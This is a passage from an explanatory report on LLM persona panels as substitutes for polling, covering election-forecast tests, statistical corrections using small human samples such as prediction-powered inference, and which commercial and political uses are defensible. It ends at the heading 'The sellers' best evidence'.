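The alternative is to get new information from people. Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch have a language model read social media users' posts and estimate each user's background and political preference. They then use a statistical model to project from those users to the population. SPIRIT also starts from posts, but uses them to describe a person whose answers the model then simulates. Cerina and Duch treat the posts as evidence of what the person thinks and have the language model classify them. A user whose preference changes can therefore change the estimate.

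Posts are a weak measure of changing opinion because people post selectively, and events influence when they do. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users support a policy and 500 oppose it. In an ordinary week, 10% of each side posts about it, so the data contain 50 supporters and 50 opponents. Then an event angers the opponents, and 30% of them post while supporters post at the usual rate. The data now contain 150 opponents and 50 supporters, so opposition appears to have risen from 50% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind.

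Weighting by age or education wouldn't fix this, because the decision to post depends on the opinion itself. Following the same users over time helps more. If the extra 100 opponents had already shown their opposition in earlier posts, the researcher can see that they are posting more about an opinion they already held. This favors a bank of regularly updated personas based on real people over a fresh sample of posts, although it still misses people who never post. Polls have a milder version of this problem, since partisans are more willing to take a survey when the news is good for their side.

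### A fair test

A test of whether a panel can follow events would have to score changes as well as levels, and could run like this:

1. Before any event, the builder fixes the model, the personas, the prompts, the weights and a rule for which news the personas will get.
2. The tester picks questions by a rule too, such as every question that a named pollster repeats within a month. This stops anyone choosing the events on which the panel happened to do well.
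3. The builder deposits the panel's estimates for each wave before the pollster publishes.
4. The tester compares them with probability-based polls that use the same wording in both waves and keep "Don't know" as an answer.
5. The tester scores the panel against two cheaper methods. One assumes no change since the last poll. The other asks the same model, with the same news, for national percentages and no personas.

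A baseline that predicts no change in opinion can be hard to beat, as Bang and colleagues found with repeated questions from a weekly poll. In these invented results for five events, the panel gets the direction right on three of the four questions where opinion moved, but still does worse than the baseline.

| | Real change | Panel's estimate | Half the panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | −6 | −9 | −4.5 |
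| Event B | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| Event C | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Event D | −2 | −6 | −3 |
| Event E | +8 | +12 | +6 |
| Average miss | 3.4 if nobody predicts any change | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Five events would be too few to test a panel. The difference between two random samples of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 2.2 points on an evenly split question, so even a perfect panel would seem to miss by about 1.8 points on average. A tester needs either dozens of events or much larger polls, and some of the events must have moved opinion a lot. Election results have no sampling error because officials count every vote, but a single count is little evidence of how opinion responded to any one event.

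The last column of the table shows the most promising result for persona panels. This panel overestimates changes in opinion, and halving its estimates reduces the average error to well below that of the no-change baseline. But a factor chosen after seeing these five results doesn't show that the correction would work for other events. The factor has to come from earlier events with polls of real people, so a corrected panel relies partly on human surveys.

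## How did persona panels do in elections whose results were not yet known?

Most tests compare a persona panel with a human survey, which has errors of its own. An election provides a count that doesn't depend on any survey. Recht contrasts the number of ballots for a candidate, a hard quantity, with the much vaguer share of likely voters who would choose that candidate today. He sees nothing wrong with forecasting the count without talking to anybody. Elections should also suit language models, because party decides most votes and the press covers campaigns heavily. Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for the method.

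### Why predicting a past election proves little

When a model forecasts an election that has already happened, which researchers call a backtest, leakage makes skill hard to separate from memory.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models voted as members of a Czech survey panel in the 2021 parliamentary election. The GPT-4o models came about as close to the result as the late estimates of three Czech polling agencies, but OpenAI trained them well after the vote, so their training data may have included the result. To estimate the effect of this prior knowledge, the researchers also asked the models directly about the election and scored the answers. Only accuracy beyond that baseline can be credited to the personas.

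Li and Yao tested GPT-4.1 only on the 2024 vote, to avoid using elections whose results were in its training data. But researchers who know the result can still tune their prompts to match it, so a forecast fixed before the vote is a stronger test.

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight used persona panels to forecast 14 competitive Senate elections in November 2026. The researchers started with a poststratification frame, a table that divides the population into about 21 million cells by combinations of traits. They calibrated it to the 2024 election result and to Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and later compared them with polling averages from the same day.

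| | Persona panel | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The errors are measured on the margin between the two main candidates. If a Democrat wins 53% to 47% and a forecast has the race tied, the forecast misses the margin by 6 points but each candidate's share by only 3. An 8.3-point error is therefore an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share.

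Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. For example, the final *New York Times*/Siena polls in six close Senate races missed the margins by 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 2.9, 3.5 and 5.0 points (Stevenson 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). The plain average is 2.1 points. The squares add up to 46.2, and more than half of that comes from the 5.0-point miss in Texas. Their average is 7.7, so the root-mean-square error is 2.8 points.

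Mean squared error is the square of the lean shared by all the races plus the square of the scatter around it. The scatter is about 6.0 points for the persona panel (8.3² − 5.7², before taking the square root) and about 5.1 for the polls (6.4² − 3.8²). Roughly two-thirds of the gap in squared error comes from the panel's stronger Republican lean, and the rest comes from its being slightly worse at predicting differences between states.

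Fourteen races are too few to show that the panel is generally worse at telling states apart, since a one-point difference in scatter could easily be luck. One extra correct winner could also be luck. The panel's lean in this election is harder to attribute to luck, but the races all took place on one day under one president, so they are little evidence of how the panel would lean in another year. The test was still a fair comparison, and the panel did not beat the polls.

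Verasight scored both methods against the returns that *The New York Times* had reported by 5 November, two days after the vote, and the published figures still use that count. Later ballots could change the errors, but they are unlikely to change which method did better. If late counting moved every race by the same amount, the panel's error would fall below that of the polls only after a shift of more than 7 points towards the Republicans. Uneven changes could matter a little more. In the 24 November results that Stevenson used, the Democrats won all six of the closest races, including Alaska by 4.3 points and Texas by 12.1.

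Polls taken nearer the election were mostly more accurate than the persona panel. Across those six races, the average misses of five national pollsters' final polls ranged from 2.1 points for the *Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. The panel's average miss was at least 5.7 points, since it must lie between the panel's lean and its root-mean-square error. Four of the five pollsters did better than that, though on fewer races and with polls taken several weeks later in the campaign. Emerson may have done no better than the panel.

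The panel's subgroup estimates had the same strengths and weaknesses as in earlier tests. Its differences between groups had a correlation of 0.79 with those in the CNN Voter Poll, so it was mostly right about which groups were more Democratic. But it understated how far apart they were, and its largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

Verasight sells human surveys and advertises that its 2025 voter interviews came within 1.5 points of the outcome on average across six contests. Freezing the forecasts kept the company from choosing a bad set-up after seeing the results, but didn't require it to build the best possible panel.

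### Why the polls and the personas missed on the same side

Both methods underestimated the Democrats, possibly because some people misreport how they voted in 2024. Many pollsters weight their samples so that the votes people report match the real result, which skews the poll when people misremember or won't admit how they voted. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024, and the only change since then is that five Trump voters now vote Democratic and no longer say they backed him. The Democrats lead by 55 to 45, but a pollster who finds only 45 admitted Trump voters weights them up to 50, and the poll shows a tie.

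Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, found that a disproportionate number of Trump's voters had stopped saying they supported him. They estimate that this understated the Democrats by about two points in a standard national poll, or one point using Verasight's data alone. If the effect was similar in Senate polls, it would explain some but not all of their 3.8-point lean.

Personas can't misremember their votes, but the persona panel may have overestimated Republican support by predicting that too many past Trump voters would stay loyal. Its frame had the right number of 2024 Trump voters, but GPT-6-sol had to predict how many had changed their minds. The panel did worst among young people and the politically unattached, and Nuttycombe and Foley found the missing Trump voters concentrated in much the same groups.

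Turnout is another likely source of error. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, explains that surveys capture candidate preferences fairly accurately but struggle to predict who will vote, because people report what they hope to do, not what they end up doing. The problem is worse in midterms because fewer people vote in them. A persona has no plans for Election Day, so the panel's builder has to model turnout from past behaviour.

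The panel and the polls both showed a Republican lead, but their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. The panel's frame relied on Pew's surveys and on the results of the same past election that pollsters use for weighting.

### Personas modelled on how people answer surveys

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) set out to forecast the 2026 House elections. The team of political scientists includes Cerina and Duch, who also developed the method of reading voters' preferences from their social media posts. The team drew on research into how people answer survey questions, which usually divides the task into understanding the question, recalling relevant facts, forming a judgement and choosing an answer.

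The personas had invented biographies and memories of major events, and some also saw news. Each persona first answered whether it would vote, then for whom. The researchers ran one weekly wave and turned it into national and district estimates with poststratification and multilevel regression, a method that estimates how small groups will vote partly from similar groups.

The forecast gave the Democrats a national lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographics had produced a Democratic lead smaller than the polling average, so the extra detail moved the forecast from below the polls to well above them. Personas assigned to judge from the news were more Democratic than those that relied on memory, although the uncertainty was large. That would fit the tendency of simulated respondents to overreact to what they read.

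The Democrats won the House. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, put them at 255 to 260 seats two days after the vote. Seats don't translate directly into a national margin, but the persona forecast was closer than the polls only if the Democrats' margin was more than 13.7 points, halfway between the two estimates. If House polls understated the Democrats by 3.8 points, as the Senate averages did, the real margin was about 12.5 points, and the polls missed by about 4 points and the personas by about 6. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias and don't claim to have established predictive accuracy.

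Persona panels don't err in a consistent direction that a buyer could correct for. In the same election, Verasight's panel leaned too far towards the Republicans, and the political scientists' panel probably leaned too far towards the Democrats.

### Forecasts anchored in past results

In *Matching-LLM*, Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024) made the most impressive forecast with a documented date, which they posted online two days before the 2024 presidential election. They had GPT-4o, without web search, vote as each of 6,571 respondents to a 2020 election survey. They then mixed the simulated vote in each state with the average of the state's 2016 and 2020 results. The mixture gave Trump 310 electoral votes, and he won 312.

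| Forecast for 2024 | Trump's electoral votes | States wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personas alone | 319 | 8 |
| Past results alone | 291 | 2 |
| Mixture, 82% past results | 310 | 2 |
| Actual result | 312 | |

The mixture's near-perfect total was partly luck. It wrongly gave Nevada's six electoral votes to Kamala Harris and New Hampshire's four to Trump, and the two mistakes nearly cancelled out. The personas alone got eight states wrong, including giving Rhode Island and Virginia to Trump and Mississippi to Harris, but missed the total by only seven electoral votes.

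In the 2020 calibration, most of the accuracy came from past election results. Personas alone missed the parties' state vote shares by 13.9 points (root-mean-square), an average of the two previous elections missed by 3.6, and the best mixture by 3.3. The weight on past results also calls for caution. It was 80% in the version posted before the election and is 82% in the current one, which is at the low end of the range the calibration supports and below its best single estimate of 90%. The forecast is 310 votes at both 80% and 82%.

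Jiang and colleagues posted a forecast for Germany's February 2025 election twelve days before the vote. They adjusted each party's simulated support using the 2017 and 2021 election results. The forecast put the three largest parties in the right order, all within about half a point of their shares of the seats, and correctly named the leading party in 14 of 16 states. But it gave the left-wing party Die Linke 4.5%, and the party won 10.2% of the seats. The personas came from a 2021 survey, and a correction based on old results is unlikely to catch a party's sudden revival.

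The same weakness caused a much larger error in 2026. The team used DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT6-luna to simulate the votes of personas based on 31,341 respondents to a 2024 survey, then combined those votes with each state's 2020 Senate result, again giving the past result 82% of the weight. The forecast from each model was a Republican majority of 52 to 48, but the Democrats won the chamber by 56 to 44.

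With that weighting, personas can hardly ever overturn a clear past result. If the Republicans won a seat by 10 points in 2020, the simulated voters would have to favour the Democrat by more than 45 points to change the forecast. In Texas, the personas favoured the Democrat, James Talarico, with both models. Adding the 2020 result changed the forecast to a Republican win, but Talarico won by 12.1 points. The team also wrongly assumed, without simulating the race, that the Republicans would hold Ohio's seat. The personas alone did little better overall, since they also predicted a Republican majority.

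Conventional poll-based forecasts came closer. Morris's own model gave the Democrats a 79% chance of winning the Senate and Silver Bulletin's gave them 82%, though *The Economist* called the contest a coin flip.

### Six models and one by-election

Unlike the forecasts above, the University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) shows how much depends on the choice of model. It describes a test on the day of a British parliamentary by-election in June 2026. Researchers from Salford and University College London built 42,265 simulated voters from census figures for age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. They gave six models the same voters, the same briefing and the full list of 14 candidates in random order. Four models simulated the whole electorate and two simulated a 1% sample.

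Labour's Andy Burnham won with 54.8% of the vote, but four of the six models predicted a win for the right-wing party Reform UK. Every model overestimated Reform's share, predicting between 38.5% and 80.5% when the actual figure was 34.5%. GPT-5.4-mini came closest, predicting 60.7% for Burnham. With 42,265 respondents, the margin of error from sampling would be about half a point, but the models' predictions for Reform differed by up to 42 points.

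All the models showed older voters and men leaning towards Reform, as expected. According to the researchers, most models missed what decided the contest, including Burnham's personal standing and the willingness of Reform's opponents to unite behind Labour. One good forecast out of six was of little use, because nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust.

One fix is to let the models read the polls, but their forecasts are then no longer an alternative to polling. Two weeks before the American midterms, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, informally asked ten chatbots, without personas, who would win the Senate. All ten predicted the Democrats after reading polls and betting markets, but six predicted the Republicans without that material.

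In *Forecasting the 2026 Victoria State Election with Silicon Sampling*, Alexander builds personas from Australian census figures, gives them news articles and has them fill in complete ballots, with preferences, for the 88 seats of the state's lower house. Alexander gives a forecast but puts more weight on which design choices change it and on what a forecaster should disclose.

### From votes to opinions

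A panel's record on elections is a limited guide to its accuracy on issues. The record can understate that accuracy, because a forecast can miss on turnout even when the panel has measured people's preferences well, and turnout doesn't matter to a poll of all adults about health care. It can also overstate a panel's accuracy on issues, because votes are easier to simulate than most opinions. The national panel that Morris and colleagues built came much closer on the congressional vote than on less familiar questions.

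The Senate test may eventually provide evidence on issue questions as well. Before the election, Verasight had the panel answer several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, whose human results were still unpublished.

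## Can a small human survey correct a persona panel?

Persona panels don't err in a consistent direction, so subtracting a standard amount can't correct them. But a pollster can estimate a panel's error on a particular question by asking a small random sample of people the same question. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for combining the two sources that works with predictions from any kind of model.

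### Measuring the gap and adding it back

The method has four steps:

1. The pollster interviews a random sample of n people and has the model answer the same question as each of them.
2. The model also answers as a much larger number of people, N, from the same population, whom nobody interviews.
3. The pollster averages the model's answers for the N people.
4. For each person interviewed, the pollster subtracts the model's answer from the person's own, then adds the average of these gaps to the figure from step 3.

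The estimate is therefore

average model answer (N people) + average of (human answer − model answer) (n people).

Suppose 62% of 100,000 personas say yes to a question. Of 1,000 people interviewed, 51% say yes, but 60% of the personas representing those same people do. The share is 9 points lower among the people than among their personas, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

If the human sample is random, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Across many random samples, the model's average answer for the people interviewed equals its average for the whole population, so the model's answers cancel and leave the human average. If 51% of the people interviewed say yes, a model that answers yes for everybody gives 100 + (51 − 100) = 51%, the same as the interviews alone. Leakage of older polls can spoil a test of a panel, but it does not bias this estimate, because the new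 interviews measure whatever error remains.

The same estimate can be written as 51 + (62 − 60) = 53%, which is the interview result plus a 2-point correction from the personas. The personas of the people interviewed are 2 points less favourable than personas in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance of the gaps ÷ n + variance of the model's answers ÷ N). When N is large, the second term is close to zero, so the margin depends mostly on n and on how much the gaps vary from person to person. If the model overstated everybody's support by exactly 30 points, the correction would remove the whole error.

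Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data with known answers, including 1.36 million galaxy images that a computer-vision model had classified. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 449 human labels without the model and 189 with it. Using the model's classifications alone gave a precise estimate that missed the true value. Opinions are much harder to predict than spiral arms, because a persona seldom states the opinion in question, while an image of a galaxy shows its arms.

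### What the personas are worth in interviews

Adding the whole gap can make a survey worse if the model predicts individuals poorly. Suppose personas' answers vary as much as people's and the correlation between them is 0.2. Then 1,000 interviews with the full correction are only as precise as 625 interviews without it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the personas a weight, w:

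human average + w × (model's average for the N people − model's average for the n people interviewed).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. To find the best weight, let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, s that of the model's answers, and ρ the correlation between the two across people. With unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

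(σ² − 2wρσs + w²s²) ÷ n.

The variance is smallest when w = ρσ ÷ s, which makes it σ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ n. A survey of m people without personas has a variance of σ² ÷ m, so n interviews plus the personas are as precise as m = n ÷ (1 − ρ²) interviews alone.

| Correlation between model and human answers | What 1,000 interviews are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 3.0 points |
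| 0.5 | 1,333 | 2.7 points |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 2.2 points |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 1.4 points |

The digital twins in the study by Peng and colleagues averaged a correlation of about 0.2, which would make 1,000 interviews worth about 1,042. At that correlation, the weight in the earlier example would be 0.2, and the estimate would move from 51% to 51.4% instead of 53%. Generating more simulated answers would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 interviews are worth 1,294 with 10,000 simulated answers and 1,333 with an unlimited number.

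The blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) reports that the few demonstrations on human-subjects data raised the effective sample size by at most about 15%, which by the formula above corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. The post attributes this to human behaviour being too noisy for any model to predict closely. For example, if people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of 0.5 and the changes between them are random, even a perfect model would have a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with a single answer, and 1,000 interviews would be worth 2,000 at most.

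The gain over a properly weighted poll is even smaller. Suppose 80% of one party and 20% of an equally large one would say yes. If personas answered only by party, their answers would have a correlation of 0.6 with real people's, making 1,000 interviews as precise as 1,563. But a pollster gets about the same gain without a language model by weighting the interviews to the correct party shares. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the weighted formula corresponds to the generalised regression estimator, a classical tool of survey sampling. Pollsters who already weight by party, age and education gain only from what the personas predict beyond those traits.

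### Dividing a budget between people and personas

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply the same idea to social science experiments. They treat human responses as the gold standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". They use the correlation between the two to measure how interchangeable they are, and provide a calculation for deciding how many of each to buy.

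Suppose a pollster has $10,000, an interview costs $5 and a simulated answer costs one cent. Spending it all on interviews would buy 2,000. If the correlation between simulated and human answers is 0.2, the best split is about 1,980 interviews and 10,000 simulated answers, which together are equivalent to 2,046 interviews. At a correlation of 0.5, the best split is about 1,946 interviews and 27,000 simulated answers, equivalent to 2,534 interviews. In both cases, at least 97% of the money goes to interviews. If the pollster instead spent half the budget on 500,000 simulated answers at a correlation of 0.2, the result would be equivalent to 1,042 interviews, about half as many as with the best split.

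The method is promising for experiments because simulated respondents tend to overstate the effects of what they read. The participants' own personas show the same overstatement, so the correction removes it on average. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka call replacing human subjects with simulated ones unreliable, and use predictions as extra measurements within randomised experiments. In their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), they advertise substantially more precise estimates of treatment effects. Such gains are possible where the correlation is high, but the claim is more optimistic than the 15% gain in demonstrations so far.

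### Honest error bars without new interviews

A client who can't wait for interviews can still get a realistic margin of error if the panel has a track record. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, by Chengpiao Huang, Yuhang Wu and Kaizheng Wang of Columbia University, explains how. Suppose 40% of people would say yes and the model's estimate is 60%. With 10 simulated answers, the usual margin of error is about 30 points, so the interval around 60% normally includes 40%. With 100 answers, the margin is under 10 points, and the interval normally excludes 40%.

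The researchers therefore look for the largest number of simulated answers that still gives honest intervals:

1. They collect earlier questions that resemble the new one and have human results.
2. For each question, they compute the interval from the first k simulated answers, for every k up to some limit.
3. They choose the largest k for which the intervals miss the human result on no more than 2.5% of questions, a condition that every smaller k must also meet.
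4. They simulate k answers to the new question and report the resulting interval.

The permitted rate is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human results are samples. When an interval misses the true figure, sampling error can push the human result back inside it, so the check is guaranteed to detect only about half of the misses.

After an adjustment for some deliberate widening of the intervals, k is also roughly the number of randomly sampled people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. On 385 questions from Pew's surveys, GPT-4o did best of eight models and was equivalent to about 58 people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, no model was equivalent to more than about 20 pupils.

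This method widens the error bars but doesn't change the estimate. The 95% coverage applies across the whole collection of questions, so it may be much lower for an unusual question. With the 231 earlier questions that the researchers used in each trial, the proven guarantee for a 95% interval is only about 86%, although in practice coverage was close to 95% or higher. The method also depends on the new question resembling the earlier ones. Pew's questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have improved their results.

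### Training the model on survey answers

A panel's builder can also use human answers to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on survey questions paired with people's answers. Fine-tuning could improve predictions for questions that nobody has asked yet, which the gap correction can't do, but it doesn't guarantee an unbiased result.

*Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model for each person, using Pew's American Trends Panel and the General Social Survey. It first trains one adjustment on everybody's answers, then keeps most of it fixed and learns a small correction for each person. Each correction is typically trained on 20 to 40 of that person's answers, which takes a minute or two on one powerful chip. The tuned model then predicts the person's answers to other questions from the same survey, which could help an organisation that can't contact its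 old respondents again. It matched or beat the accuracy of earlier personalised models, and the correction stored for each person was more than 40 times smaller, which makes it practical to tune a model for every member of a large panel. But better predictions for individuals need not give better toplines, as the digital twins showed.

Success on one survey is also limited evidence of success on others. Lee and colleagues point out that much of the work on fine-tuning, including that of Suh and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues in 2025, trains and tests models on data from the same source. A good score then shows that a model can fill in the missing parts of a familiar survey. A pollster who wants to use the model on another organisation's survey, on a group that the training data barely covered, or in a later year needs a separate test for each.

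Lee and colleagues' results give some reason to expect losses. When they wrote personas from the answers in four other surveys and used them to predict the General Social Survey, the errors ranged from 0.167 to 0.192, compared with 0.151 for a single demographic label. They put these personas in prompts, and fine-tuned models may transfer better. Keeping a model current is harder, because a model trained on answers from 2024 has learned that year's opinions, and updating it takes new human answers.

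Fine-tuning doesn't seem to fix the relationships between answers either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between people's answers in the World Values Survey. Neumann and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also gave inconsistent figures for the public as a whole.

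A pollster can fine-tune a model and then correct it with the gap formula, but shouldn't use the same answers for both. A model makes smaller errors on people whose answers it has seen, so the gap measured on those people is too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their test on house prices it made the margins of error too narrow. One remedy is to divide the respondents into groups, for example five, train the model on four, measure the gap on the fifth, and repeat until the gap has been measured on every group. Trying many prompts and keeping the one that best matches the interviews is a milder form of double-dipping.

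### Where a correction goes wrong

The guarantee of an unbiased estimate covers only the question, population and date of the human sample. Using the gap measured on one question to correct another can increase the error. In Verasight's first test, the personas' figure for approval of President Trump was 3 points too low, while their figure for limiting local zoning rules was 31 points too high. Applying the Trump correction to the zoning question would have added 3 points, making that figure 34 points too high. *Validating language models as study participants* argues more generally that a model's success on some tasks is not sufficient evidence that it will succeed on related ones.

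The measured gap between the panel and the human survey also goes out of date. If opinion changes because of news the panel doesn't include, applying last month's correction reproduces last month's result.

Personas can't repair a biased human sample, because the interviews set the level of the estimate. A pollster who corrected a persona panel with Pew's opt-in sample would estimate that about one in ten Americans has been to the International Space Station, even if the personas gave sensible answers. Song and colleagues found that when people's willingness to take part depends on the opinion being measured, every method gives a biased estimate, including the human survey alone. Adding personas then narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate. If willingness depends only on known traits, such as age or education, versions of the method that weight the interviews can correct the bias.

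Small groups benefit least, although pollsters most want help with them. With 50 interviews in a group and a correlation of 0.2, the personas raise the effective number to 52 and cut the margin of error from 13.9 points to 13.6. In very small groups, the personas can make the estimate worse, because the pollster has to estimate the best weight from the same few interviews. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues cite a proof that the weighted method beats interviews alone only when the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2). At a correlation of 0.2, the pollster therefore needs more than 27 interviews. For the seven or so Black Republicans in a poll of 1,000, the correlation would have to be above 0.45.

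Using the gap for the whole public to correct each group's figure does not solve the problem. In the earlier invented example, the topline was exactly right but every group's figure was wrong, so the gap was zero and would correct nothing.

### A hybrid poll for a breaking event

These rules suggest how a pollster could combine personas and interviews after a sudden event, when the personas' profiles can't show who has noticed the news or how they reacted to it. The design below assumes a panel of 10,000 people recruited at random.

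1. Before any event, the pollster writes a persona for every member from their stored answers, then fixes the model, the prompts and a rule for which news the personas will get.
2. On the day of the event, the model answers as all 10,000 members. The pollster can publish the result as a forecast, with a margin of error based on how far the panel missed after earlier events.
3. The same day, the pollster invites 600 randomly chosen members to answer the question and say how much they have heard about the event, and spends three days chasing those who don't reply.
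4. Once 450 have answered, the pollster weights them for nonresponse, calculates the gap and publishes the corrected estimate.
5. Each later wave uses a new random sample and a new gap.

The forecast on the first day would be very rough. If the model had been as accurate as a survey of 25 people on earlier events, its margin of error would be about 20 points. Even that margin would be unreliable, because few panels have a long record of events. With 20 past events, the method of Huang and colleagues guarantees only about 63% coverage for a nominal 95% interval.

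The pollster would also have to wait for more than the first hundred replies before publishing. People who answer at once probably follow the news more closely, so their opinions may differ from those of people who answer on the third day. Weighting the replies by stored answers about news habits would help, but only with differences that those habits explain. Personas also overreact to news, but this matters less because the interviews remove the average error.

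The corrected estimate isn't available until the interviews are finished, so the personas save money but not time. If persona and human answers have a correlation of 0.3, the personas reduce the margin of error from 4.6 points to 4.4. At a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it to 4.0. The pollster could match the precision at 0.3 by inviting another 56 panel members.

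## Which uses are defensible, and what should be disclosed?

Correcting a persona panel takes interviews, which many buyers hope to avoid. Whether they can defensibly use a panel alone depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A researcher misled by a persona about a draft question loses an afternoon. Far more harm can follow if legislators mistake a simulated figure for public opinion, and they may never discover the mistake.

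The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, set up a task force on AI, with chairs from Microsoft and Gallup. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rate simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses they consider. They distinguish between testing a questionnaire, filling gaps in human data and replacing respondents. Adding two common commercial uses to these three gives a five-step scale.

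| Use | What an error costs | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a questionnaire | A wasted revision | The personas find faults that the researcher planted |
| Rehearsing messages | A good message dropped too early | The panel ranked earlier messages as people did |
| Filling gaps in a human survey | Wrong answers mixed in with real ones | The model predicts hidden real answers better than a standard method does |
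| Guiding a decision | Whatever the wrong choice costs | How often the panel pointed the wrong way on similar decisions |
| Publishing a figure as public opinion | A misled public that can't check the figure | New human interviews on the same question |

### From drafts to decisions

Personas are well suited to testing a questionnaire's mechanics. They can fill it in hundreds of times and expose broken skip patterns or combinations of answers that send people round in a loop. A researcher can plant ten such faults and count how many the personas find. Personas are worse at showing which words will confuse people, because a model understands more than many respondents do. *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024) examined whether simulated answers could speed up the design of open-ended questions and reached the conclusion stated in its title. The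 researchers worked at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs its own human panel.

NORC states its public position in the title of its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, but it hasn't abandoned synthetic respondents. The programme of JSM (2026), a large statistics conference, lists NORC's Leah Christian as co-author of an August talk on integrating them with probability-based human panels.

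A campaign testing messages on a persona panel can use only the panel's ranking, because personas overreact to what they read. It might use the ranking to cut twenty drafts to five, then test those on voters. The main risk is that the panel rejects a good draft, which then never reaches voters. Adding two randomly chosen rejected drafts to the voter test would help check the panel's ranking. Verian, a company that sells human surveys, accepts this kind of use in low-risk settings with many past comparisons, provided the campaign targets the general public and not a niche audience.

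Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team worked out rules for political parties in "Fake Plastic Voters", a paper on simulated focus groups. The rules turn on three things:

- If a party wants to understand how people make sense of politics, Novelli's team advises against simulation, because silence and embarrassment carry much of a focus group's meaning. If it wants to test a message or a stance, simulation may be acceptable.
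- The risk must be low. Internal brainstorming qualifies, and a decision to enter an alliance with another party doesn't.
- The personas should be neither characters that a chatbot invents nor digital twins, which raise legal problems and take more computing. Novelli prefers a synthetic population that matches the public's mix of traits without copying anyone.

Across the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, personas with a few demographic facts matched the overall results as well as detailed twins did, although Novelli treats twins as the most accurate kind of simulation. A party that wants only overall results would therefore gain very little by taking on the legal risk of using twins.

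Using a model to fill gaps in survey data is riskier than it looks, even though most of the data are real. If some respondents skip the question on party, a model can guess their party from their other answers. Rothschild and colleagues suggest checking that the guesses are possible (a 65-year-old woman shouldn't be recorded as using birth control) and that guessed party splits about evenly, with women, younger people and minorities leaning Democratic. A model that stereotypes would pass the second check, because it gets the direction of these group differences right but exaggerates their size. A better test is to hide answers that people did give and compare how accurately the model and a conventional method guess them. Even this can't rule out that the people who skipped the question differ from those who answered.

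Filling in answers for whole groups is riskier still. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that simulated answers will be less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach. Verian lists "cautiously boosting small subgroups" among acceptable uses, which seems to conflict with its own warning that simulation makes the problem worse for seldom-heard groups. The results for Black Republicans support that warning.

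Using a panel for a decision is defensible when a human poll would cost more than the mistakes it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a poll costs $10,000, and that on similar past decisions the panel favored the wrong option 25% of the time and a poll did so 10% of the time. The poll then reduces the chance of a mistake by 15 percentage points, so it is worth buying if the wrong choice would cost more than $10,000 ÷ 0.15, or about $67,000. A mistake in choosing between two packet designs may cost less than that, but a mistaken product launch would cost more. To make this calculation, the client needs the panel's error rate, which sellers seldom publish in a form that anyone can check.

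In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), campaign practitioner Allen Porter describes a campaign manager who asks an AI model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The model promptly lists the arguments that worked and the groups that may have moved. Porter objects that "no voter actually gave" this answer, though he doesn't claim it is wrong. He thinks such answers are dangerous because they sound reasonable, whereas a campaign would throw out absurd ones. Simulation is also poorly suited to this task, because the panel would have to detect an overnight change in opinion.

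### The sellers' best evidence

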